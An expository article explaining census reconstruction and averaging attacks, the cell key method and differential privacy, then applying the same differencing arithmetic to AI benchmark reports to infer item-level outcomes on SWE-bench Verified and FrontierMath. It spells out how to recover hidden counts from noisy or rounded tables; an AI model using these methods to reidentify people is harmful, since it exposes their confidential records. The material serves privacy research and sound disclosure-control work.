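Muralidhar's *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) objects to an earlier account, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, so there was no reason to trust the one the Bureau happened to find. In response, Abowd and colleagues used the solver to find, for each block, the largest share of records on which any two solutions could disagree, with age measured in bands. That share was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, which means only one set of records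 fits the tables for each of those blocks. Anyone can prove this from public data alone. Nationwide, no solution can differ from the swapped file on more than 20.1% of records.

Extra tables can allow more records to be reconstructed. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of the 34 tables, only 65% of blocks had a single solution. Adding the two tables back uniquely determined the records of another 14.3 million people.

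A reader may be certain about some records even when the whole block has several solutions. In *Research highlights*, Desfontaines describes a method by Liu and colleagues that proposes statements, such as "exactly one person in this block is aged 70", and then uses a solver to check whether each one holds in every solution. The method is meant for offices that publish only a few tables.

An attacker who reconstructs a record in the swapped file with certainty may still be wrong about the person. With ages grouped into bands, the swapped records agree with the original answers for 96.4% of people overall, but for only 74% in blocks with fewer than ten residents. Even a perfect reconstruction of such a block may include a household that the Bureau moved there from somewhere else.

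### Matches by chance

*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) points out that the Bureau reported a match rate without working out how many matches random guesses would produce. A large block contains people of most ages, so a made-up 34-year-old will often match someone.

Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks with the sizes, ages and sexes of the 2010 population. They then drew random combinations of age and sex and found a match in the block 52.6% of the time. To add race and ethnicity, they assumed that a guesser would assign everyone the most common combination in the block, which is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the 46.48% match rate that the Bureau had reported for its reconstruction at the time. They concluded that the reconstruction did little better than a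 random number generator with a simple rule for race.

They saw further evidence in an experiment where the Bureau swapped half of all households before making the tables. The match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%, which makes sense if most matches were accidental.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation counts matches too generously. One real man aged 34 could match any number of random guesses, whereas in their own comparison each real record can match only once. The final version also reports that swapping half the households has a larger effect, reducing the share of exact matches to 32.7% and matches by age band from 91.9% to 62.6%.

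The argument from chance is also much weaker for small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, Ruggles and Van Riper's random guesses matched on age and sex only 2.6% of the time. The reconstruction got all five characteristics right for 30% of people in these blocks, or 74% if the age only had to fall in the right band. In *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, Ruggles still considered the error rate too high for an intruder, but accepted that very small blocks might pose a risk and suggested merging them with larger ones.

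### People who differ from their neighbours

An attack can match most of a population without revealing anything about the people it could harm. In *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack*, Desfontaines imagines a block of 100 people, of whom 95 are White and spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 39. Listing five White people of each age would match about 95% of the residents but reveal nothing about the other five, who are the ones disclosure could harm.

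The Bureau's second experiment lets us look at such people separately. Abowd and colleagues linked the reconstructed records to lists of names by block, sex and age, and read off each named person's race and ethnicity. They used commercial data from around 2010 and, to imitate an intruder with accurate information, a list taken from the census itself. For comparison, they also guessed race and ethnicity in two ways from the make-up of the block alone. One method always chose the most common combination, and the other chose at random in proportion to how common each combination was.

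With the commercial data, guessing the most common combination was right for 45.9% of the people linked, while the reconstruction attack was right for 41.2%. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) had called this kind of guess a "simple inference non-attack", since census tables are supposed to show which groups live where.

The results look very different for a smaller group. These people lived in blocks with only one solution, were the only person of their sex and age band in the block, and differed in race or ethnicity from the most common one there. The table shows how often each method was right about the people it linked, using the accurate list of names.

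| Method | Everyone | People who stood out in their block |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the most common combination | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion | 66.3% | 20.2% |

Over the whole population, the reconstruction is barely more accurate than a guess. For people who stood out, it is right 19 times out of 20, while the guess that is most accurate overall is almost always wrong. About 3.4 million people stood out. An intruder with accurate names could link 2.4 million of them to a reconstructed record, and would be right about 2.3 million of those. Swapping had prevented links to most of the others. With the commercial data instead, the intruder would have been right about 560,000 people.

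Critics can still question how much harm this does, because race is often visible and *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, states that there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Abowd and colleagues respond that race was only an example, and that the same method could reveal an adopted child or a household that breaks the occupancy limit in its lease. They did not attempt to reconstruct households, however.

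Both sides agree that an attack's results must be compared with guessing. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents described themselves as White in 2020. A guess that a particular resident is White will probably be right, and would be just as likely to be right if that resident had never filled in a census form. The published tables leak information about a resident only if they allow a better guess than tables made without that resident's answers.

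The same standard applies to item outcomes. If a model passed 90% of the items in a test, a reader who guesses "passed" for every item is right 90% of the time. An attack with the same accuracy may have recovered nothing, unless it can identify some of the items that the model failed.

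## How much noise does it take to stop reconstruction?

The attacks on the Canadian and American censuses exploited particular tables and rounding rules. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed more generally that a reader can recover nearly all of the hidden data if an office answers enough questions about the same people and every answer is close enough to the truth.

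They represent a confidential dataset as a string of n zeros and ones, one for each person. A 1 might mean that the person claims a benefit. Each question is about how many people in a chosen subset have a 1. The office's answer can differ from the true number by at most E.

Suppose there are five people, numbered 1 to 5, and E is 1. The office publishes a count of 4 for people 1, 2 and 3. The true count must be at least 3, so all three have a 1. The office publishes a count of 0 for people 3, 4 and 5. The true count is at most 1, and person 3 has a 1, so people 4 and 5 each have a 0. The two published counts reveal all five values even though each count is off by 1.

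That reader was lucky that the errors pushed both counts to an extreme. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why a reader with answers for every possible subset can do without such luck. The reader looks for any string of zeros and ones that fits every published answer to within E. At least one exists, since the true string fits. Suppose the reader's string has a 0 for some people who really have a 1. One of the subsets consists of exactly those people. Its true count is the number of people in it, while the reader's string gives a count of zero. Both counts are within E of the published answer, so they are at most 2E apart, which means there are at most 2E such people. The same argument applies to people who wrongly received a 1, so the string has at most 4E mistakes.

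With 20 people and errors of at most 1, the reader gets at least 16 values right. With errors of up to 5% of n, the reader gets at least 80% right. But if 80% of the people have a 0, guessing 0 for everyone also gets 80% right.

A group of n people has 2^n subsets, more than a million when n is 20, so no statistical office could answer a question about every subset of a town's residents.

### Fewer questions

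Dinur and Nissim also proved a version that needs far fewer questions. The reader asks about random subsets, and the number of subsets only has to grow in proportion to n. But the answers must be more accurate, because the number of mistakes is at most proportional to E². The attack recovers nearly everything if E is well below the square root of n (100 for a town of 10,000 people).

The square root arises because mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a string is wrong about m people. A random subset contains about half of them, and each invented 1 in it makes up for a missing 1. The string's count for the subset will still typically differ from the true count by √m/2 or more, which is at least 10 for 400 mistakes. If E is 2, a difference of more than 4 rules the string out, so each random subset has about a two in three chance of eliminating it. The reader needs many subsets because there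 are many wrong strings to eliminate.

The reader can use linear programming, a standard technique, instead of testing the strings one by one. It quickly finds a list of fractions between 0 and 1 that fits all the answers, and the reader then rounds each fraction to 0 or 1.

Errors somewhat larger than √n can stop this kind of reconstruction. Cohen and colleagues describe an office that picks half of its records at random, answers every question from those, and scales up the results. If zeros and ones are equally common, an attacker can expect to get at most about 75% of the values right, by learning every value in the sample and guessing the rest. But the office may have revealed everything about the people in the sample, so preventing reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy.

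Barnardisation's adjustments of 1 or 2 don't grow with the number of people or tables. A 1991 enumeration district of 400 people had about 25 published counts per person. The square root of 400 is 20, and an error of 20 would make most counts for such a small area worthless. Dwork and Nissim describe the same dilemma in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, where an office must either answer far fewer questions than it has records or add so much noise that the database becomes almost useless.

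Census tables don't cover random subsets, so the theorem doesn't prove that anyone could have reconstructed that district. But Cohen and colleagues point out that reconstruction also works with counts of people who share several characteristics, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth. The efficient version of the attack needs only 75% of the answers to be accurate. The danger arises when many tables group the same people in different ways, while much less noise is enough to protect a single table that puts each person in one cell.

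### The cell key method

The cell key method, first proposed by the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), prevents a reader from averaging out the noise in repeated copies of a count. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used it for the 2021 census of England and Wales. It works in three steps:

1. The office gives every record a random number, called a record key, which never changes.
2. For each cell in a table, the office adds up the record keys of the people in it. The sum determines the cell key.
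3. The office looks up the cell's true count and its cell key in a fixed table, which gives the amount to add or subtract.

Suppose the office calculates a cell key by adding the record keys of the people in the cell, dividing by 256 and keeping the remainder. Three people have record keys of 41, 200 and 97. These add up to 338, so the cell key is 82. If the look-up table gives +1 for a count of 3 with key 82, the office publishes 4. It publishes 4 every time these three people form a cell, even if another table describes them differently, so repeating the query reveals nothing new.

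Now a fourth person, with a record key of 130, joins the group. The record keys now sum to 468, so the cell key is 212. If the look-up table gives 0 for a count of 4 with that key, the office again publishes 4. Subtracting one published count from the other gives zero, which hides the extra person.

An empty cell has no record keys to add up, so ONS gives each category of each variable its own random number and uses these numbers to choose which zeros to raise to 1 or 2. It lowers the same number of small counts to keep the overall total stable. It does not raise zeros for impossible combinations, such as a child under five who is in the labour force.

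In a typical 2021 dataset, the noise altered about 14% of cell counts. ONS had already swapped records, changing the location of 7% to 10% of households and 2% to 5% of people in communal establishments. Fewer than 1 in 100 swaps crossed a district boundary. According to ONS, there is therefore a high chance that a published count of 1 was altered by the noise, or comes from a record that ONS swapped or filled in for missing data.

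In addition to using noise and swapping, ONS checks each request for a table on its website against several rules. It does this because the website lets users build their own tables, and someone could combine an extremely large number of them to identify people.

| What ONS checks | Rule |
|---|---|
| Size of the table | At least one person per cell on average |
| Number of variables | At most four for the two smallest types of area, and five for larger areas |
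| Empty cells | At least 40% of cells must not be zero |
| Cells with one person | If fewer than half the cells are non-zero, at least half of the non-zero cells must be above 1 |
| Dominant category | At least 20 people must be outside a variable's most common category |

Other rules limit small row and column totals, and tables that appear to reveal a characteristic of everyone in a group. The website releases a table only for the areas that pass, and doesn't tell users which rule the other areas failed.

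### Averaging over different splits

A reader can sometimes get around the cell key method by obtaining the same total from different groups of people. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) demonstrated this on the type of algorithm behind TableBuilder, an online tool for Australian census tables. The algorithm adds noise within a fixed range, gives the same group of people the same noise, and hides small counts.

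Suppose an attacker wants the exact population of a suburb whose residents fall into four age groups. The four groups can be divided into two sets in seven ways. For each way, the attacker requests the number of people in each set and adds the two answers. Every set is different, so each answer has its own noise. The seven sums might be 101, 98, 103, 99, 100, 102 and 99. Their average is 100.3, so the best guess is 100.

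With m categories there are 2^(m−1) − 1 possible splits, or 1,023 for eleven categories. If the noise is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to +2, its variance is 2. Each sum includes two independent noise values, so the average over k splits has a variance of 4/k. With 200 splits, the typical error is 0.14 of a person, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives the exact count about 99.96% of the time.

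By running the attack on a large group with and without the people in a hidden count, the attacker can recover that count too.

Asghar and Kaafar first tested this on artificial data, using software built on the Australian algorithm. The software added noise of up to 2 and hid every count of four or fewer. They tried to recover the number of people in each of 107 categories. With 100 queries per category they got 104 right, including all six hidden counts that weren't zero, and with 400 they got all 107.

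They also tried to recover the number of people of each age in an extract of US census data with 32,561 records. The table shows the share of the 111 ages whose counts they recovered exactly, averaged over 100 runs.

| Largest noise | 100 queries per age | 200 queries | 400 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 88.4% | 93.4% |

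Keeping the range of the noise secret wouldn't help much. An attacker can compare the published total for a group with the sum of its published numbers of men and women. The gap combines the noise in all three numbers, so the attacker can infer the range from the largest gaps. With 200 such comparisons, this works more than 95% of the time if the noise goes up to 5. Asghar and Kaafar recommend publishing the range, which helps honest users judge their results.

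For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar did not run the attack on real census data. They reported the weakness to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which, by their account, acknowledged that it applied to TableBuilder and planned to limit each user's queries, give unregistered users only highly aggregated data, and monitor usage logs. They welcomed tighter access but doubted that a limit on queries would be enough, since 100 queries per count remove most noise of up to 2. Monitoring is also difficult, because an attacker can hide the relevant queries among ordinary ones.

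The ABS could also calculate each total from the noisy cells without adding separate noise. Different splits would then reveal much less, but the errors in the cells would add up and make large totals less accurate. If the ABS keeps adding separate noise, that noise has to grow in proportion to the square root of the number of queries to stop the attack.

### What consistent noise reveals

Adding the same noise to every count that covers the same people can itself leak information. Suppose an attacker knows that nine of the ten people in a group are married and wants to learn whether the tenth is. The attacker requests the size of the group and the number of married people in it. If the tenth person is married, both counts cover the same ten people and get the same noise, so the published figures match. If the figures differ, the tenth person is not married. Matching figures are weaker evidence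 that the tenth person is married, because counts of nine and ten with different noise can match by chance. Asghar and Kaafar credit this attack to earlier researchers.

Repeated publications create a similar problem. The Office for National Statistics' *Statistical Disclosure Control update and Differential Privacy suitability assessment*, from December 2024, gives an invented example in which an area has one resident of mixed ethnicity with a certain level of qualification in June 2024 and two in June 2025. If the people in a cell stay the same, the cell key method gives it the same noise each year, so a change in the published count always reflects a real change in the population. Anyone who knows that one person of mixed ethnicity has moved in can work out the newcomer's level of qualification.

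If ONS used new record keys each year, a change in a published count could come from the noise rather than from a change in residents. But a cell whose residents stayed the same would then get fresh noise every year, and a reader could average the published counts to estimate the true one.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the probability of a published result. Let M be a random method for producing results, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

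P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 10% more likely. With ε = 1, the record can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Suppose a reader knows everyone else's records and thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person's record is included. After seeing a result with ε = 1, the reader can be at most 73% sure that it is included.

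An office can achieve this for a count with the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number z with probability density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|).

Small amounts of noise are the most likely, but the noise has no maximum. Adding or removing one person changes the true count by 1, which shifts the noisy count's probability curve by 1 and changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε. With ε = 1, that is about 1.4, and the noise exceeds 3 in either direction about 5% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14.

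Publishing more results increases the privacy loss. If an office publishes two results with independent noise, the limits on their probabilities multiply, and e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), so the total loss is the sum of the values of ε. An office can set a maximum total in advance, called a privacy budget. A table that counts each person in only one cell uses ε of the budget once, rather than once per cell, because adding or removing a person changes only that cell. But 100 such tables of the same people use 100ε.

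To keep the total ε at 1, the office could give each of the 100 tables an ε of 0.01, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to each cell. A reader who averages the same count over all 100 tables still has a typical error of 14, ten times the error from a single table with ε = 1. Averaging therefore can't undo the protection, but the noise makes each table almost useless for small areas.

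A relaxed version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which allows less noise. The noise then only has to grow with the square root of the number of queries, the same rate that Asghar and Kaafar found necessary to stop their averaging attack.

The cell key method can't meet the strict definition if its noise has a maximum. Suppose the noise is at most 5 in either direction. A true count of 10 can then be published as anything from 5 to 15, and a true count of 9 as anything from 4 to 14. A published 4 therefore rules out a true count of 10, and no value of ε allows that. The relaxed definition allows such results if they are rare enough.

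In *On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy*, Sadeghi and Chien (2023) calculated how small δ can be for the Australian method. For a single count, δ can't be smaller than the probability of the most extreme downward noise, however large ε is. In an example with noise from −11 to +11 and a variance of 10, that probability is about 3 in 10,000. Reducing the variance to 4 lowers it to about 5 in 100 million, but also weakens protection at small values of ε. Their analysis covers one count, large enough that noise can't make it negative, so it doesn't show how much protection remains after thousands of overlapping tables.

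### Why ONS kept the cell key method

In its December 2024 paper, the Office for National Statistics considered differential privacy for new population and migration statistics based on administrative records. It decided to continue developing record swapping and the cell key method. It does not claim that these methods are differentially private.

ONS's main objection to differential privacy concerns the privacy budget. Many researchers will use the data over several years, and ONS can't know in advance which tables they will need. It considers differential privacy best suited to a fixed set of results. The difficulty is real, but privacy loss adds up even if an office doesn't track it.

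ONS also had trouble with small counts in a 2019 pilot on mortality data. Noise turned some zeros into negative numbers, and correcting them made rare categories look more common than they were. The cell key method avoids this by never subtracting more than the count itself. It also leaves some zeros unchanged, which is another reason it doesn't meet the strict definition.

ONS has nevertheless moved closer to differential privacy. The new noise will roughly follow the Laplace curve, whereas the 2021 noise was closer to a bell curve. The number of possible keys will rise from 256 to 4,096, which lets ONS make larger changes with very low probability. It plans another trial of differential privacy and will study whether the cell key method meets the relaxed definition.

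### The American ban on noise

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau chose it because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the Bureau's own reconstruction attack. The Department of Commerce's June 2026 order against random noise, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), now rules out differential privacy for new products. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) lists record swapping and synthetic data among the forbidden methods, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 approach either.

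Desfontaines argues that attacks become much easier without noise, because an attacker can treat every published figure as an exact equation. Rounding is still allowed, but its errors are also limited in size, and Dinur and Nissim's result applies to any such errors, random or not. Rounding to the nearest 5 changes a count by at most 2, so it can't protect a large population if the Bureau publishes enough overlapping tables.

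The remaining option is to publish less. The Census Bureau says the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of its data, especially for small areas and small groups. It plans to release a trial product in mid-2027 and use the public's comments to decide how to protect the 2030 census.

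## What can a reader work out from overlapping evaluation reports?

The evaluation reports discussed below contain no deliberate noise, so only the rounding of percentages obscures the exact counts. On a benchmark with a few dozen items, a reader can often recover the exact count from the rounded percentage.

### From percentages to counts

Suppose an evaluator tests a model once on each of n items and the model passes k of them. The score is k/n, so one more pass raises it by 1/n. Let w be the rounding step, which is 0.01 for whole percentages and 0.001 for tenths of a percent. All the scores that round to the same published figure lie within a range of width w. If 1/n is larger than w, that range contains only one possible score, so the reader can recover k. This works for fewer than 100 items with whole percentages and fewer than 1,000 with tenths.

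Above that limit, each published figure could stand for about n × w different pass counts. For example, if a test has 290 items and scores are rounded to whole percentages, a score of 29% could mean 83, 84 or 85 passes.

Below the limit, some percentages are impossible. On a 40-item test, 30 passes give 75% and 31 give 78% when rounded, so no model can score 76% or 77% in a single run. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) used the same reasoning to find errors in psychology papers. GRIM is short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 must be wrong. Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of the 260 recent articles they examined from leading journals, and about half of those 71 appeared to contain at least one impossible average. *GRIM*, a guide to the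 scrutiny software, explains that the test also works on percentages.

An audit by OpenAI shows that reported percentages can be converted to exact counts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that engineers reviewed from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks and too wide in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had other faults. These last three percentages can only correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, which add up to 82, or 59.4% of 138.

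### Four sizes of the same programming test

Developers have not always used all 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later fixed the remaining tasks and used all 500. Epoch uses 484, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Some need internet access, for example.

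These sets overlap heavily, but subtracting one developer's score from another's reveals nothing about the tasks that differ, because the scores belong to different models and each developer used its own software and settings. Subtraction works only if both scores come from a single run of one model, counted over two sets of tasks.

A further difficulty is that GPT-5's reported score doesn't match any whole number of passes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gives the score as 74.9% on the 477 tasks, but 357 passes would be 74.8% and 358 would be 75.1%. An average over several runs would explain the figure. For example, 357 passes in one run and 358 in another would give an average that rounds to 74.9%. This is an inference, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention averaging.

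Averaging over runs makes it harder to convert a score into a count of passed items. With r runs of n items there are r × n outcomes, and the reader can be sure of the total only if r × n is below 1/w. Two runs of 477 tasks produce 954 outcomes, just under the limit of 1,000 for scores rounded to a tenth of a percent, but three runs exceed it. Even an exact total over two runs doesn't show how many tasks the model passed in each.

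Epoch's page does contain a comparison of the right kind. To show that its 16 exclusions hardly matter, Epoch recalculated a public leaderboard result for a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini. It gives the score as 59.9% on all 500 tasks and 59.8% on the remaining 484. Neither figure is possible for a single run. With 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 points, so a score can be 59.8% or 60.0% but not 59.9%. With 484 tasks, 289 passes give 59.7% and 290 give 59.9%, so no score rounds to 59.8%.

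The simplest explanation is that Epoch swapped the two figures by accident. If so, both figures are possible, as 299 of 500 tasks and 290 of 484, and GPT-5 Mini passed 9 of the 16 excluded tasks. That is 56%, close to its success rate on the rest, which supports Epoch's point that the exclusions make little difference.

None of this exposes a secret, because the tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the human programmers' solutions are public. In the 2026 audit, every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of at least some tasks or solutions from memory. Subtraction matters more when the evaluator is trying to keep the items hidden.

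### Subtracting FrontierMath scores

FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its first three tiers range from hard undergraduate problems to early research problems, and Tier 4 has the hardest problems. Until a revision in June 2026, Tiers 1–3 had 290 private problems and Tier 4 had 48.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from March 2026, reports that OpenAI has 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and that Epoch holds out the other 20 entirely. It also reports that OpenAI has the text of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237, so Epoch is withholding just the solutions to the other 53. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that withholding these solutions lets Epoch test models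 against answers that no AI developer has.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the 48 Tier 4 problems and 25% of the 28 that OpenAI holds. Because both sets have fewer than 100 problems, each percentage corresponds to only one whole number of solved problems, 18 and 7 respectively. The model therefore solved 11 of the 20 held-out problems, or 55%, which Epoch's published figure confirms.

Tiers 1–3 are large enough for rounding to hide some information. The table shows what a reader can infer from each percentage alone and after comparing it with the others.

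| Problems given to GPT-5.4 Pro | Published score | Possible counts from that score | Possible counts after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 290 in Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 144, 145 or 146 | 145 or 146 |
| The 237 whose solutions OpenAI holds | 52% | 123 or 124 | 123 or 124 |
| The 53 whose solutions Epoch holds out | 42% | 22 | 22 |

The overall count can't be 144, because that would leave 122 solved problems among the 237, and 122 of 237 rounds to 51%. An integer solver applies the same reasoning to rounded census tables, but here the numbers are small enough to work through by hand. If Epoch had published only the first two percentages, subtraction would have shown only that between 20 and 23 of the 53 problems with held-out solutions were solved.

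A reader can infer very little about individual problems even from exact group counts. If a model solved 18 of 48 problems, there are about 7.3 trillion possible sets of solved problems. Knowing that it solved 7 of the 28 other problems and 11 of the 20 held-out ones reduces this to about 199 billion. A reader who knows only the overall score does best by guessing that GPT-5.4 Pro failed every problem, which is right for 62.5% of them. If the reader also knows the split and which problems belong to which group, the best guess is "solved" for the held-out problems and "failed" for the others, but this only raises the accuracy to 66.7%.

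### Problems that only one model has solved

Epoch also counts how many problems at least one model has solved. A reader can combine these counts with the overlapping scores of individual models.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compares GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, three models that use a lot of computing power. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. It must therefore have solved four problems in both runs (6 + 6 − 8), two only in the first and two only in the second.

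Before this comparison, models had solved eight Tier 4 problems in total. GPT-5 Pro solved a ninth in both runs, and no other model had solved it. The reader therefore knows how every model tested up to then had done on that problem, which gives a complete column in the table of item outcomes.

A reader can use the same numbers to isolate another problem that Epoch didn't single out. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including the new one, so it had solved only seven of the eight older ones. Epoch states that the three models together solved all eight older problems, so GPT-5 Pro must have failed one of them twice, while Gemini 2.5 Deep Think or Grok 4 Heavy solved it.

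Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, from January 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that models had solved before and four new ones, for a total of 15. That raised the number ever solved to 17, and GPT-5.2 Pro failed two problems that earlier models had solved. In March, the number ever solved was 20, but Epoch's post that month describes only two first solutions, one by GPT-5.4 Pro and one by another GPT-5.4 setting. The third must have come from a test between the two posts, unless Epoch had corrected an older result.

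Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) makes a similar count for Tiers 1–3 with far more runs. It pools 127 runs of various models, which together solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once, and counts the problems that only one group of runs solved. The 32 runs of GPT-5 contributed only one such problem, so the reader knows that the other 95 runs all failed it.

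These columns have no labels, however, so a reader who isolates one problem in October and another in January can't normally tell whether they are the same. Epoch's commentary sometimes links them by naming the mathematician who wrote a problem. In its January post, for instance, Epoch reported that Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, wrote two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. GPT-5 had been the first model to solve one of them, and GPT-5.1 the first to solve the other.

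An outsider can also learn more about a hidden problem's content from such remarks than from subtracting scores. Epoch mentions that Joel Hass, who wrote one newly solved problem, studies low-dimensional topology. In March it reported that GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work on another problem.

### Two repaired problems

The clearest way to isolate an item is to change it and leave everything else alone. Epoch AI did this on 23 January 2026, when it repaired two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

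One problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch could regrade the models' existing answers. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch corrected it and reran that one problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Epoch then adjusted the scores and named the models that had answered correctly. The words in brackets below are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

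| Model | Solved the problem with the faulty grader | Solved the problem with the faulty statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Yes | No credit |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | Yes | No credit |
| GPT-5 Pro | Yes | No credit |

If Epoch had changed the scores without explaining why, readers could still have seen the change, because each problem is worth about 2.1 percentage points, enough to show up in whole percentages. If neither problem had counted before, a reader who knew that Epoch had repaired two problems could tell that a model whose score rose by two problems had solved both. If the score rose by only one problem, the reader would need the changelog to tell which one.

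Repairs like these are ideal for differencing because the evaluator reuses the old results for all the other items, whereas a full rerun could change them. Evaluators have a good reason to do this, since retesting one problem takes much less work than retesting 48.

A large benchmark gives more protection. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 items, so each score rounded to a tenth of a percent covers about 12 possible counts of correct answers. Suppose a model passes 85% of the items and the evaluator removes one. If the model had failed that item, its exact score rises by about 0.85/12,000, and the chance that this changes the rounded score is only about 7%. If the model had passed the item, its exact score falls by a smaller amount, and the chance is about 1%. When the rounded score does change, a rise shows that the model failed the removed item, and a fall shows that it passed.

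### One failure out of 41

The June revision was much larger. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected 12 others. That left 43 problems. Two are public samples, so 41 are private.

A reader can't use the old and new scores to find out how a model did on the seven removed problems. Even if Epoch had kept all of a model's old answers, a difference in the number of passes could come from the removals or from the corrections. In January Epoch changed two problems and named the models that had solved each, but in June it changed 19 at once without listing the outcomes.

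In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4. On 41 problems, that score means the model solved 40 and failed one. It can't come from a single run on all 43 problems, including the public samples, because 42 out of 43 is 97.7%.

A reader can also use the scores to narrow down the number of problems. OpenAI's table gives 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If both scores come from single runs, the only numbers of problems up to 100 that can produce both 97.6% and 87.8% are 41 and 82. A test with 42 problems could produce Astra's 97.6%, but not 87.8%. An evaluator who publishes several precise percentages may therefore reveal the size of a test.

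One figure in the table, 83.0% for the earlier OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, doesn't match any whole number of solved problems out of 41. Solving 34 would give 82.9%, and solving 35 would give 85.4%. An average could give 83.0%, but only over at least 20 runs of the 41 problems. More likely, somebody rounded 82.9% to 83% and later added a zero.

Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, explains that Epoch counts a problem as solved if any model has solved it in any run. All the Tier 4 problems now count as solved, even though Astra scored below 100% because it failed one of them in the run behind its score.

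The reader can't tell from the score which problem Astra failed. If Astra solved the last problem in the same run, the one it failed must be among the other 40, all of which some earlier model had solved. If it solved the last problem in a different run, the one it failed could also be that last problem.

The reader knows much more about the last unsolved problem. Every earlier model had failed it in every attempt that Epoch counted. The article also names the problem's author, again Jay Pantone. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

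### Which run a score comes from

Most mistakes in this kind of arithmetic come from combining figures that aren't comparable. The QbitAI article gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on the revised Tier 4, or 37 of 41, while OpenAI's table has 87.8%, or 36 of 41. Both scores cover 41 problems, and the difference probably comes from different runs or settings rather than a change to one of the problems. OpenAI states that its table shows each model's best score at any level of effort, so even two figures in the same column may come from different settings.

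Evaluators can also change the limits on a model's work between reports. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) tenfold and reran several of the best models. In a trial of the higher limit, GPT-5's score on the same Tiers 1–3 problems rose from 25% to 29%, a gain of about a dozen problems. A reader who thought a correction to the benchmark had caused that gain would infer outcomes that never happened.

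Some recorded failures come from connection errors and don't measure the model's mathematical ability. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro on the old Tier 4, the connection to Google's servers kept failing, and Epoch marked three of the 48 problems wrong after at least ten retries. The published score of 19% means nine passes and 39 failures, including those three. Grok 4's result was affected more, with connection errors on eight problems and only one pass.

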